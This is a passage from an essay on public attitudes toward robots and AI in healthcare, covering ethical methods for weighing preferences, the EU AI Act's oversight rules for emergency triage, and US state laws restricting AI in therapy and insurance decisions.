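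A third view is that people's attitudes are reactions they might correct if they thought about them more. Views about women and race that we now recognise as prejudice were once extremely common. A hospital in 1900 that gave in to patients who refused to see a woman doctor would have wronged the doctor. The comparison is limited, because a patient who refuses to deal with a robot doesn't wrong the robot. If his preference harms anyone, it is the other patients, who may have to wait while a nurse sees him. The effect on them seems a better test than whether his reaction is irrational. A hospital can easily respect a preference that does little harm to others, even if the reason for it is poor.

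The Sparrows wanted to give older people most of the say, but only after they had thought the issue through. They proposed a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample meets for an extended period, questions experts on both sides and then votes. They said the options should include more expensive human care, or human care for fewer hours, rather than just a robot carer or no carer. The Sparrows predicted that such a poll would reject most of the jobs that researchers had proposed for robots in aged care.

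Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, argues that a future in which robots provide all the care would be a dystopia if judged by the objective parts of welfare rather than by people's happiness. If he is right, residents could be content with their robots and still be missing something important, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor guide to their welfare.

### Testing preferences against ethical theories

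Savulescu and colleagues combine these views in a procedure for making policy. First, they would screen the survey data and discard answers that depend on wording or mood, or that come from an unrepresentative group. Where possible, they would also compare what people say with what they do. In their example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said in surveys that they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do. (The two groups may differ, since women who wouldn't end a pregnancy may be less likely to have the test.)

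Policymakers, with help from ethicists, other experts and members of the public, would then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory it is consistent with. If it conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, policymakers should ignore it, however popular it is. If the theories conflict with each other, public attitudes should count for more.

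Moral theories support some of the preferences people expressed in the Moral Machine data about self-driving cars and reject others. Most people preferred to save the larger group. Utilitarianism supports this, and so does a simplified version of contractualism, which asks what we would choose if we didn't know which of the people involved we were. People also tended to save women over men, which both theories reject, as does the Kantian principle of treating everyone equally. The theories disagree about saving the young. Utilitarians favour it because the young have more life ahead of them, while a German ethics commission that took a broadly Kantian approach prohibited any distinction by age.

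Much of the evidence on triage would do badly at the screening stage because the American survey on emergency rooms was small and forced people to choose, and the European one reached very few older people. A utilitarian would probably accept the night-time triage system. Many contractualists would too, because a patient who didn't know who she would be would face a 2% risk of a bad ranking instead of 10%. If she worried most about ending up in the worst-served group, she might insist that nurses rank the patients who don't speak the language. A Kantian might want the hospital to be able to give every patient a reason for their place in the queue. All three theories could allow the system with conditions, so they would give little support to a complete ban.

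The theories disagree more about who should get the last ventilator, and public opposition to a machine should carry more weight there. But Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for cases in which some theories support a widespread intuition and others reject it. Their example is also about what a car should do, and ethical theories offer much more guidance on whom to save than on whether a machine may choose. Someone also has to decide which theories count as reasonable, and the public may not agree with that choice either.

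A referendum would avoid relying on experts, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu warn in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. A yes-or-no vote on robot triage would have this problem, since many people's answers depend on whether a doctor can overrule the robot.

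### Emergency triage under the EU's AI Act

European law doesn't reserve triage for humans. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the EU's draft guidelines include systems that rank emergency patients without formally assessing them, but exclude tools for managing medical appointments.

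So the Act treats emergencies more strictly than routine bookings, as the public seems to. Software for a physiotherapy waiting list could still be high-risk under Article 6 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*) if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that listed EU laws cover and that needs an outside safety assessment. Many medical devices meet both conditions.

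A hospital may use a high-risk system only under certain conditions. Article 14 requires the developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, reverse its output and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Patients significantly affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, which meets some of the demand for accountability.

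The Act doesn't require a nurse to approve each ranking before it takes effect, so a robot could call patients in by itself while a nurse supervises. Even if she does have to approve its rankings, the law can't guarantee that she will check them first.

These duties don't apply yet, unlike the ban on inferring emotions in schools. The EU had planned to apply them to triage systems from August 2026. Validaitor, a company that checked the European Commission's pages in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for emergency triage and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A robot that takes patients' temperatures and also ranks them might fall into both categories. Until the duties apply, hospitals have to rely on other rules, such as those on medical devices and data protection.

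### American state laws on therapy and insurance

Some American states have gone further and reserved particular decisions for professionals. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work, and for treatment plans if they review and approve them. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. It also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

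The Illinois law restricts therapeutic communication as well as decisions. A robot that only listened and comforted, and left every decision to a therapist, could still break it by communicating with a client as a therapist would. This restriction fits the low ratings Europeans gave robot psychotherapists, and Weizenbaum would presumably have approved of it. But it disadvantages people who can't afford or find a therapist. They can probably still talk to a general chatbot that isn't sold as therapy, but it may be less safe than a program designed for therapy.

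Other states have dealt with insurance claims, the task for which Pew's respondents were least willing to accept AI. Since January 2025, a California law has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on data about groups, which addresses the fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally and use independent medical judgement. This requires more than a final check, although a regulator can't easily tell from a signature how much thought the director gave to the review.

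California's rule lets software approve a claim but not refuse one. This works for insurance because approving one patient's scan doesn't usually mean refusing someone else's. In an emergency department, a robot that moved one patient up the queue would make others wait longer, without any human having decided that they should.
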